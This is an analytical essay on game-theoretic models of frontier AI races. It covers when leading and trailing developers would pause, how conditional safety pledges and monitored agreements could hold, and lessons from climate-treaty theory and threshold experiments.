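*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about distant laggards. In its model, two rivals learn about a risky technology and repeatedly choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader's level, it deploys early despite the risk. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up,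 because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

A laggard's hostility and capability can partly substitute for each other in making a race dangerous. Stafford and colleagues' main result is that an uneven race is more dangerous than a tie when the harm of losing, multiplied by the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology works, is high enough. Each factor must also exceed its own minimum, so a laggard does not gamble if its technology is useless, however desperate it is, or if it can live with defeat, however capable it is. They suggest, for example, that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might. A gambling laggard can also make the leader more reckless, since the leader may hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

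The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about when a weak laggard is dangerous. In Stafford's model, a laggard can cause a disaster even with an attempt that has little chance of winning, so the attempt is often not worth the danger. In Roussel's, a laggard endangers nobody unless it wins. For training methods that might produce scheming AI models, the better assumption depends on whether an AI model some months behind the frontier could do catastrophic damage. If it could, a distant laggard has more reason to be careful, and the leader has more reason to want the laggard to sign the pledge.

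There is some evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

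This is weak support for the models. The researchers looked for the effect after the data had failed to support either of their preregistered hypotheses. In the full analysis, it was barely significant when they controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when they did not (p = 0.113). The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so players faced no risk of a shared disaster.

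OpenAI and Google are close enough to Anthropic that cutting corners on safety could help them win, but probably none of the three considers a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. The Chinese developers may be too far behind to gain anything by cutting corners, although national rivalry could make losing seem much worse to them than to an American competitor.

### Not knowing who is ahead

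Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to Armstrong's model and studied how secrecy about capabilities affects a race. Their "decisiveness" measures how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning, and equals 1/σ in Roussel's notation. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting then greatly raises a developer's chance of winning.

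When capabilities are secret, a weak competitor cuts safety because it cannot tell whether its rival is far ahead or equally weak. When capabilities are published, competitors that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, since the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader, but those that learn they are close cut it drastically. The net effect depends on decisiveness. In a simulation with W = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found openness safer than secrecy below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Roussel's σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, above that threshold, and σ of 0.2 to 5, below it.

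Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with historical cases. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik made Soviet capability public and showed that the two sides were close. The United States prioritized its own delayed program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the competition under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

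The researchers chose only one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or secret capabilities, and they chose it to illustrate the model, so the cases are a weak test of it. The missile race is still a useful warning for AI companies, because the side that raced to catch up was not behind. Two developers that each believe the other has something better in its laboratory could both act like laggards. Disclosure would correct that mistake. But if being first was close to decisive, revealing that the top three were almost level could make them less careful.

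### What changes when the assumptions do

Most of these models allow each player a single choice. Real developers can slow down for a month, see whether their rivals follow, and speed up again, so a pause need not lose them the race. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a player would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival. In the repeated version of the RAND model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development has high payoffs in the meantime. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which a follower always races while the leader may pause, so again only the leader gives up speed.

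Armstrong's and Roussel's models also stop when somebody wins, but a laggard that keeps going can cause a disaster later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats a follower that starts six months behind and never slows down as a separate source of catastrophe. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, the race became more dangerous, because each side received less of the benefit of its own safety work and so did less of it. A leader in this situation cannot make itself safe by winning carefully, so the laggard's promise is worth more to it.

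Adding competitors mostly makes restraint harder. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, W = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. But when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, more teams lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

Roussel's first formula extends to three developers if q is the chance that any other developer wins. Suppose a third developer is 0.1 behind the second. If the other two pause, the leader pauses once C reaches 0.73, the second developer at 2.9 and the third at 3.7. The last developer is the hardest to hold to a mutual pause, so including it in a pledge could be a mistake if it is too far back to matter. Stafford and colleagues find that, at intermediate levels of hostility and capability, a three-player race with two leaders and one laggard can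 be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

Roussel, Stafford, Emery-Xu and the RAND researchers write about states. Applying their results to companies changes two of the numbers, with opposing effects. The winner's advantage, W, is probably smaller, since a company in second place can still earn a lot. If current revenue were the only prize, W would be about 0.14, based on the revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. In Roussel's example, the laggard would match a leader's pause at any C once W fell below 0.26. A developer that expects the winner to dominate the whole economy would estimate a much higher W.

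Catastrophe may also be a smaller loss for a company. A firm that cares only about profit cannot lose more than its entire value, so its C is zero in Roussel's model. With W at 1, neither the leader nor the laggard would pause, even if the other did. A company's willingness to slow down in a winner-takes-all race therefore depends on whether its executives and investors count the loss of their own and other people's lives.

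Finally, the calculations assume that both sides agree about the danger. If they don't, a worried leader cannot make up for an unworried laggard, because each has to reach its own threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that cares a lot about avoiding disasters lowers its own safety when its rival cares less about avoiding them.

A developer that is confident in its own safety work is less willing to pause. If the laggard in Roussel's example believes that it could race with a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, its threshold for pausing when the leader has paused rises from 2.8 to 10.4. Distrust of a rival's safety work has an even larger effect on the leader. If the leader believes that a racing laggard would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, it pauses alone only once C reaches about 68, up from 4.3, because racing keeps the more dangerous developer from winning. Its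 threshold if the laggard pauses is still 0.39. A leader with a small lead and a low opinion of its rival's safety work would therefore gain more from a conditional pledge than any other developer in these models, provided it could check that the rival was keeping its word.

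## What happens when each developer can watch and answer the other?

A developer that can see its rivals' progress can adjust how careful it is over time. It can slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. In principle, two developers could keep a conditional pledge this way without signing anything. But one of them has to slow down first, and what it loses while waiting for the other to respond depends on whether it is leading or trailing.

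### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds, so it grows by one unit per unit of time at full speed. Safety research raises a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no danger, at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A firm at full speed therefore gains capability faster than the threshold rises, and neither firm can make the threshold rise faster.

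While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. This risk tends to grow the further the firm is above the threshold, and there is none at or below it. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because the more capable firm's existing models remain above the threshold until safety research catches up.

Until a disaster strikes, firm i earns profits at the rate

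e^(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall by less with its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm cares only about its profits and discounts future ones at rate r. In Roussel's one-shot race, a firm that cared only about profits would not pause if second place was worthless. In this model neither firm wins permanently, so each always has an income to protect.

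Pacing means advancing no faster than safety work can keep up with, which in this model is speed g. Whether the firms pace depends on the effective hazard, λ_eff. This is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing rate. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behavior |
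|---|---|
| λ_eff < (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race, and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is impossible |
| (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ_eff ≤ (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| λ_eff > (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

In these equilibria, each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm can gain from any position by changing only its own strategy.

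A racing firm advances faster than a pacing one by 1 − g. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Below the lower cutoff, that growth is worth more to them than safety, so neither wants a deal. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's capability keeps rising. Above the upper cutoff, the danger outweighs even that loss, and a leader gains by pacing for a while against a rival that never slows down.

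Between the cutoffs, two firms tied at the threshold would both be better off pacing, but if one races, the other does best by racing too. This is where assurance about the rival matters. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. So does greater patience, because the worst risks come late in a race.

### The leader waits while the laggard catches up

Until the two firms are level, only the leader holds back, and it gives up its lead by doing so. The laggard races at full speed, while the leader pauses if it is above the threshold and moves at speed g if it is at the threshold. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both pace. The laggard adds no danger while it catches up, because danger depends only on the more capable firm's distance from the threshold. If the laggard slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all.

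Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and the laggard's is 0.10. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the leader paces while the laggard races, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, and whether the leader should have waited depends on what happens after that.

If the laggard never slows down, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its future profits are then worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it refuses to wait. But if both firms pace after they tie, the paper's payoff formula gives the leader 0.370. Applying the same formula to the laggard, and to an enforceable rule that makes both firms pace from the start, gives a fuller picture:

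| Value of future profits, per unit of each firm's current profit rate | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader waits, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both pace from the start, with the lead intact | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Both firms prefer either form of pacing to a race, but the leader does best under a speed limit, a rule on how fast capability may grow, because it keeps its lead, while the laggard does best if it can catch up first. Compared with a race, letting the laggard catch up first gains the laggard about five times as much as it gains the leader. A laggard may therefore resist a pledge that slows everybody equally, even though it prefers that pledge to racing, in the hope that the leader will wait for it.

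The numbers only illustrate the argument. With r at 3, a dollar of profit one unit of time from now is worth 5 cents today, and nobody has estimated the other values for real developers. The order of preferences is more informative than the sizes of the gaps.

### When the leader refuses to wait

A leader never waits if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it also refuses to wait if it expects the laggard to keep racing after catching up, as in the example. Even if it expects the laggard to pace, it may still refuse to wait if its lead is too wide or its models are too far above the threshold.

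A wide lead makes waiting less attractive because the leader's reward for waiting is the laggard's restraint, which starts only when they tie. Until then, the laggard's progress reduces the leader's profits. With the example's numbers, a leader on the threshold will wait for a laggard 0.10 behind but not for one more than about 0.29 behind. In the one-shot models, a wide lead made the leader more willing to slow down, because it could give up part of its lead and still win. Here there is no finish line, so the leader can't win before the laggard catches up. But above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits no matter how wide its lead is.

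Distance above the threshold matters because the danger continues throughout a pause. If safety is far behind, the pause is long, so the leader gives up a great deal of growth and a disaster may strike before the pause has done any good. In the example, even two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause once they were about 0.65 above the threshold, a distance that safety research would need 1.3 units of time to cover. Profit-maximizing firms may therefore reject a pledge negotiated after capability has far outrun safety, even though the danger is greater by then. If they also counted the harm to other people, they would accept longer pauses.

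Firms can also make their behavior depend on the past. Suppose two firms start tied at the threshold, and each paces as long as the other does but races forever once either stops. This strategy is the model's closest equivalent to an unsigned conditional pledge. If the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, the threat of racing keeps both firms pacing whenever permanent pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing.

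Hidden internal models make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival has anything to respond to. When the risk is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between developing and releasing a model is short enough. They may therefore gain by letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can hope that its restraint will lead its rival to show restraint too. Gan's first paper, from November 2026, quantifies how much rivals respond to each other when nothing binds them. In its model, three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research and cannot change it later, so the model measures how they respond to each other's plans.

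Racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt, and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the labs would finish it only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

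These calibrations are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months are the model's output and depend on those inputs.

The gap is large because a lab and the industry count the costs of speed differently. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before it is worth accepting. For a racing lab the answer is

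Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this is about 8.3% per month of delay. Under a common rule, it is only r, or 0.25%. The lab counts a third of the danger it creates, and it also worries about losing the prize, a worry that the common rule removes.

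The next table shows what happens if one lab slows down and the other two choose their best response. The last column applies the formula for winning the prize to the resulting arrival dates.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of its rivals | Catastrophe risk if it slows alone | Catastrophe risk if all three slow | Its chance of the prize if it slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
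| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

Restraint by one lab achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that would result if all three labs were bound by the same rule, and the restrained lab bears nearly the whole burden. If it alone goes down to 0.06%, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth and each rival's more than doubles, whereas everyone's more than triples if all three do so.

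This gives a lab a strong reason to demand a condition, but a promise alone would not be enough. At the coordinated pace, each lab would still gain by secretly speeding up, because a month of delay is worth much less than the 8.3% it requires.

Audits such as those in the White House accord of September 2026 do not solve this problem in the model, because they leave each lab free to choose its speed. Suppose audits persuaded every lab to raise the share of its computing power going to safety research from 5% to 25%. Racing labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking both increases from the computing power that serves customers. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter more productive, so the risk falls only to 66%, compared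 with 63% if they kept to their original speed.

Audits therefore help, though the labs offset part of the added safety by going faster. The model does not measure how well auditors find problems. It also overstates how freely the labs can take computing power from customers, because it leaves out the revenue they would lose. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule reduces the risk to 4%. That is a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, so each lab has less to gain from a pledge.

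### How long a leader can stop and stay ahead

A lab that slows down alone falls behind immediately if its rival is equally advanced, but a leader can slow down for some time before its rival catches up. Gan's second November paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leading country has if its rival is six months behind. The laggard advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. This absorption closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the laggard's progress.

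If the leader halts, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. It progresses quickly at first, but there is less and less left to copy, and its own research is slow. With constant research speeds, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of copied progress to the laggard's own research when the leader stops. The six months and the 12 months are assumptions that the paper takes from the AI Futures Project. What the model infers from them is how much the laggard must be copying.

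This extra time depends on the laggard being weak on its own. A rival six months behind that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months rather than six, because it would have more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. By the same formula, a rival three months behind with equal computing power would need about 2.6 months. American labs with similar resources are probably closer to this case than to the 12-month case.

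A leader that uses its full 12 months for safety research can reduce the danger a great deal, if the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If it lasts until both have finished, a pause by the leader alone achieves little:

| | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
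| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the first assumption, a short pause reduces risk only slightly more if the laggard joins. If both countries stop for 12 months, the risk is 27%, two percentage points lower than if the leader stops alone. The laggard's promise matters mainly because it allows a longer pause and preserves the lead, which the leader would lose entirely by stopping alone for 12 months.

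A leader could also slow down without stopping, but a rival outside the agreement limits how much it can slow. A research share of 0.06% suits three labs with no outside rival, but it would let the foreign laggard overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the labs would need a share of at least 0.85%. With a small penalty for delay included, a share of 2.5% minimizes the global risk, which is still 57%. The pledge is therefore less useful to its signers when a laggard refuses to join.

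### What an agreement changes

The same paper then analyzes when two countries could agree to pause and keep to the agreement. In its main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0.

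A country gains by cheating unless the chance of timely detection is at least 32%. At that chance, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the same as the payoff from complying. The less time a laggard needs to catch up, the more intensively the leader has to monitor it to reach that chance. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the paper's assumed monitoring cost, the agreement works only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to detect and respond to a secret advance.

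At the start of the pause, the laggard would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a laggard that cheats later can move faster. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and to 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap in capability has not changed. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs a month to restart its program, the agreement ends after 14.8 months.

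Committing both sides to the same safety research, and verifying it, extends the main example to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting. This is encouraging for a pledge that combines a safety practice with a slowdown, if someone can verify the practice.

The results are less encouraging for close competitors. The rival with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost but enough at half that cost. For the rival three months behind, monitoring would have to cost less than about two-fifths of the assumed amount. Close competitors may trust each other's technical ability more than that of a developer far behind, but they have less time to discover that a promise was false.

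The agreement is harder to sustain when the countries expect unequal shares of control after a race. The main example assumes equal shares. If the leader instead expects 60%, it gains 1.62 from the agreement and the laggard gains 1.38, before monitoring costs. The leader stays honest if its chance of being caught in time is at least 17%, but for the laggard that chance must be at least 43%. With this split, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. As in Roussel's model, the leader gains somewhat more from mutual restraint, and the laggard is harder to hold to it.

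The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable with the payoffs above, because a country that answers a secret advance gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. But if the countries believed that a race would carry the full 80% risk in the table, a leader that caught the laggard cheating would rather let it win than join the race, so monitoring could not deter anyone at the start. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race would be low enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement would work until month 10.4.

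Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself, even though the leader in the baseline restarts and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the laggard would gain less from breaking the agreement, and the leader could be more patient.

### A developer that believes it is safer

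So far, neither side has objected to the particular rival that would benefit from its restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in 2025, considers a developer that believes it could deploy powerful AI more safely than its competitor. The paper uses "leader" to mean whichever developer deploys first, so its argument applies to developers whether they are ahead or behind.

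Suppose a working AI is worth V to the developer that deploys it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I, and a failure costs both developers D. If a developer thinks its own AI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival, its gain from deploying first instead of letting the rival do so is

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival).

If the two probabilities are equal, the last term disappears, which is why the size of the disaster does not matter in the paper's basic model. If the developer thinks it is safer than its rival, the last term is positive, and the paper calls it the "saviour premium". A worse disaster then gives the developer more reason to race.

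Suppose I is 20, D is 100 and π_self is 90%. If the rival's system is equally safe, the developer wants to deploy first once V exceeds about 22. If the developer thinks the rival's system has only an 80% chance of being safe, that threshold falls to about 11. At 70%, it wants to deploy first if the AI has any value, because stopping the rival from deploying makes up for the cost. Both developers can reason this way if each believes its own system is safer, although they cannot both be right.

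The paper attributes this motive to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, based on their public explanations for building frontier models. This is an interpretation of their statements, and commercial motives would produce much of the same behavior. But a leader that sincerely holds the belief has a non-financial reason to refuse unilateral restraint, because it believes that giving up first place makes a disaster more likely. It would also object to the pacing equilibrium in which it waits for the laggard to catch up.

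A pledge that slows both developers equally avoids this objection, because the leader stays in front. A pledge that makes the rival safer also reduces the premium. In the example, if the rival adopts a practice that raises its chance of deploying safely from 70% to 85%, the premium falls from 20 to 5. The leader will change its estimate only if it believes that the rival has adopted the practice and that the practice works, so evidence about training methods may matter more than a promise about speed.

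Monitoring could be harmful late in the race. Early on, a leader can take time for safety work if it sees that no rival is close to deployment. Near the end, a laggard that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first. The paper suggests sharing the prize to reduce that temptation.

A trailing developer may consider the leader reckless and itself safer. An equal slowdown would then keep the leader ahead, so the trailing developer has reason to sign only if the pledge makes the leader safe enough to make up for the lost chance of overtaking it.

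## Who would sign a threshold agreement first, and who would hold out?

A developer deciding whether to sign a pledge has to consider what its rivals will do if it refuses. Refusing may be profitable if they go ahead with the pledge anyway, but if its refusal stops the pledge, the race continues as before. The participation threshold determines which outcome the developer should expect.

In the example where A leads B by 3 months and B leads C by 9, the practice delays any developer that adopts it by 5 months. If A adopts it alone, B moves into first place and gains $35 billion a year, so B would like a pledge that binds only A. But if the pledge takes effect only when both A and B sign, B can't move ahead by refusing. A would keep racing, and B would stay second with $25 billion a year, the same as it would earn by signing. B would also give up the lower risk of disaster. C is too far back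 for its signature to matter.

The same calculation for larger penalties shows whose signature the threshold has to require:

| Yearly profit gained by staying out while the other two adopt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 months | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Penalty of 10 months | 0 | 35 | 10 |
| Penalty of 13 months | 0 | 35 | 45 |

Any developer with a number above zero belongs on the list. The leader can't move up in rank by staying out, because it is already first.

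A threshold that only counts signatures can fail here. Suppose the pledge takes effect once any two of the three sign. C loses no rank by signing, so it might sign early. A's signature would then put the pledge into effect without B, and B would overtake A. So A would wait for B to sign, and B would have good reason to delay.

The order of adoption also matters. If A goes first, it sits in second place until B follows, but if B goes first, it stays second and A can then follow and still lead by 3. With a 10-month penalty, nobody loses a place if C goes first, then B, then A. This order works for any penalty, because each developer slows down only after every rival behind it has. But B has to trust A to follow. Once B has slowed down, A's lead is more secure, and its only reason to slow down too would be to lower the risk.

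### A prize for overtaking

B is no longer indifferent if it expects to overtake A. If B would draw level with A after a year and then pull ahead, a joint 5-month delay costs it about 15. Over ten years of racing, it would earn 25 in the first year and 60 in each of the other nine, for a total of 565. If B cared only about profit and a disaster would wipe out all of it, B would still sign a pledge that removed the risk entirely, as long as racing carried more than about a 3% chance of disaster.

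B has more reason to refuse a pledge that rules out the training methods it was using to catch up. If B then stays second for all ten years, it earns 250 and would sign only if racing carried more than about a 56% chance of disaster. Because the agreement can't reach its threshold without B, B can block it by refusing.

Russia held such a veto over the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized ones that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the others could no longer reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. A holdout gains power as others sign, so a developer that expects a reward for joining has a reason to sign last.

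### When a coalition holds together

Economists who study environmental treaties have a standard test for whether a group of signatories will last. Let π_i(S) be what player i gets when the members of the set S have an agreement. The agreement is stable if

π_i(S) ≥ π_i(S without i) for every member i, and

π_j(S) ≥ π_j(S with j) for every outsider j.

An agreement is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds that the agreement must also be profitable, meaning members do better than they would with no agreement.

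In a simple case, six developers are identical, with none ahead or behind. A developer loses 5 by adopting the practice, and each adoption lowers the shared risk by an amount worth 2 to everyone. No developer would adopt alone, since it would lose 5 and gain only 2.

| Number that adopt | Each adopter gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
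| 6 | 7 | none left |

The agreement is stable only with three signatories. If one of three leaves, the remaining two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 1. If one of four leaves, the other three continue, and the one that left gets 6 instead of 3. All six would be better off if everyone signed, but members would keep leaving until only three remained, because only then would another departure end the agreement.

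Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly found that when many countries share a resource, treaties that no outside authority can enforce do little better than no cooperation. The result holds in both a model of who signs and on what terms, and a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate after one cheats.

A demanding threshold is vulnerable to renegotiation. Suppose the six developers agree that the pledge lapses unless all of them sign. Each should then sign, to get 7 instead of 0. But if one refuses, the other five can get 5 each by going ahead anyway, and the holdout gets 10. A developer that foresees this will refuse. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) compares two concepts of stability that differ in how the remaining members respond when one leaves. In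 one, they stay together, which keeps stable groups small. In the other, they split up and act alone, so even a group of all six can last.

Close rivals can more believably threaten the harsher response because quitting the pledge protects their rank. If B quits, A loses 35 a year by keeping the pledge, so B should believe A when it says it will quit too. If A had an 8-month lead, it could keep the pledge alone without losing its place, so its threat would not be believable. A country that keeps cutting emissions after a neighbor quits still gets cleaner air, which gives it a reason to continue. A pledge between close competitors may therefore be easier to maintain than a climate treaty, at least if each can tell when the other has quit.

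Later models let countries differ in how much they give up and how much they gain. Inequality alone tends not to produce larger coalitions, because the countries that gain least drop out. If one of three signatories in the example valued each adoption at 1.5 instead of 2, its payoff would be −0.5 and it would leave, unless the other two gave it part of their gains. Letting players form separate groups, such as an American pledge and a Chinese one, does not help much either. According to VoxEU, Barrett's result also holds for two agreements when there are many players.

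The theory is probably too pessimistic. Osmani and Tol point out that it cannot explain treaties with high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made free riding less attractive than the simple models assume. A threshold pledge among AI developers has no such penalty unless governments or large customers add one.

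### Threshold games in the laboratory

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested whether people reach a threshold when they start with unequal resources. They put students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everybody kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose it.

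The computer made the payments in the first three rounds, which put €36 into the account. In equal groups, it took the same amount from every player. In unequal groups, it took the full €36 from three players, leaving them with €28 each while the other three still had €40. The players then needed to contribute another €84.

An equal split of that amount, €14 each, would leave a rich player with €26 and a poor one with €14. If nobody paid anything more, a rich player would end up with €20 on average and a poor one with €14. A rich player therefore gains €6 from equal payments, and a poor player gains nothing. The poor player is in much the same position as B, which keeps its rank whether or not the pledge goes ahead. If the rich pay €16 each and the poor €12, the rich gain €4 and the poor €2, so everybody has a reason to reach the target.

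Without communication, 5 of the 10 equal groups succeeded, but only 2 of the 10 unequal ones did. Among other groups, whose players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay, 7 of 10 equal groups and 6 of 10 unequal ones succeeded. Tavoni and colleagues found that in the successful groups, inequality tended to disappear over the course of the game, and the rich players showed early on that they were willing to pay more.

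These numbers are so small that a gap as large as the one between 2 and 6 successes would appear about one time in six even if announcements had no effect. Other experiments do support the value of talking, with limits. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind on its investments, but it made no difference to committed free riders.

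The rich do not always take the lead. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) found that poorer players made the greater effort, sometimes about twice that of richer ones. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* describes a game between rich and poor players in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues got the rich to contribute more by adding an intermediate target and putting players' assets at risk if they missed it. Rich players then made up for some of what the poor did not pay. For a safety pledge, this suggests an early checkpoint with its own consequences, so that a leader can learn before the end whether the others are contributing.

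Milinski accepts that real negotiations are more complex but told the Max Planck Society that it could be "a huge mistake" to dismiss the findings. Six players is about the right number for frontier AI, and the shared loss after a missed target resembles a shared disaster. The games are less realistic about competition, which matters most for leaders and laggards. A player who pays nothing keeps some money but does not take over the income of one who paid. A developer that holds out might take over a competitor's income, so the experiments probably make cooperation look easier for the leader than it would be. The students also play for tens of euros, answer to no investors, and can see every payment, whereas outsiders can see little of a company's training methods.

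In the experiments, non-binding announcements seem to help people who want to cooperate but are unsure of each other. Such announcements should change nothing if players only want an advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence about developers that all want a pledge but expect others to refuse than about a trailing developer that expects to overtake the leader.

### Who should move first?

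In the autumn of 2026, this question started a public argument among people who mostly agreed about the danger. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked a strategy he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA says that companies worried about AI alignment must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also says that concerned employees should quit whatever their role, and that concerned countries should restrict AI even if others race on.

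Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander most prefers a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, Alexander does not think the safer side should surrender, just as a country that favors nuclear disarmament should not scrap all its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In an earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause grows exasperated with an opponent who keeps treating a proposal for both the United States and China to pause as a proposal for America to stop alone.

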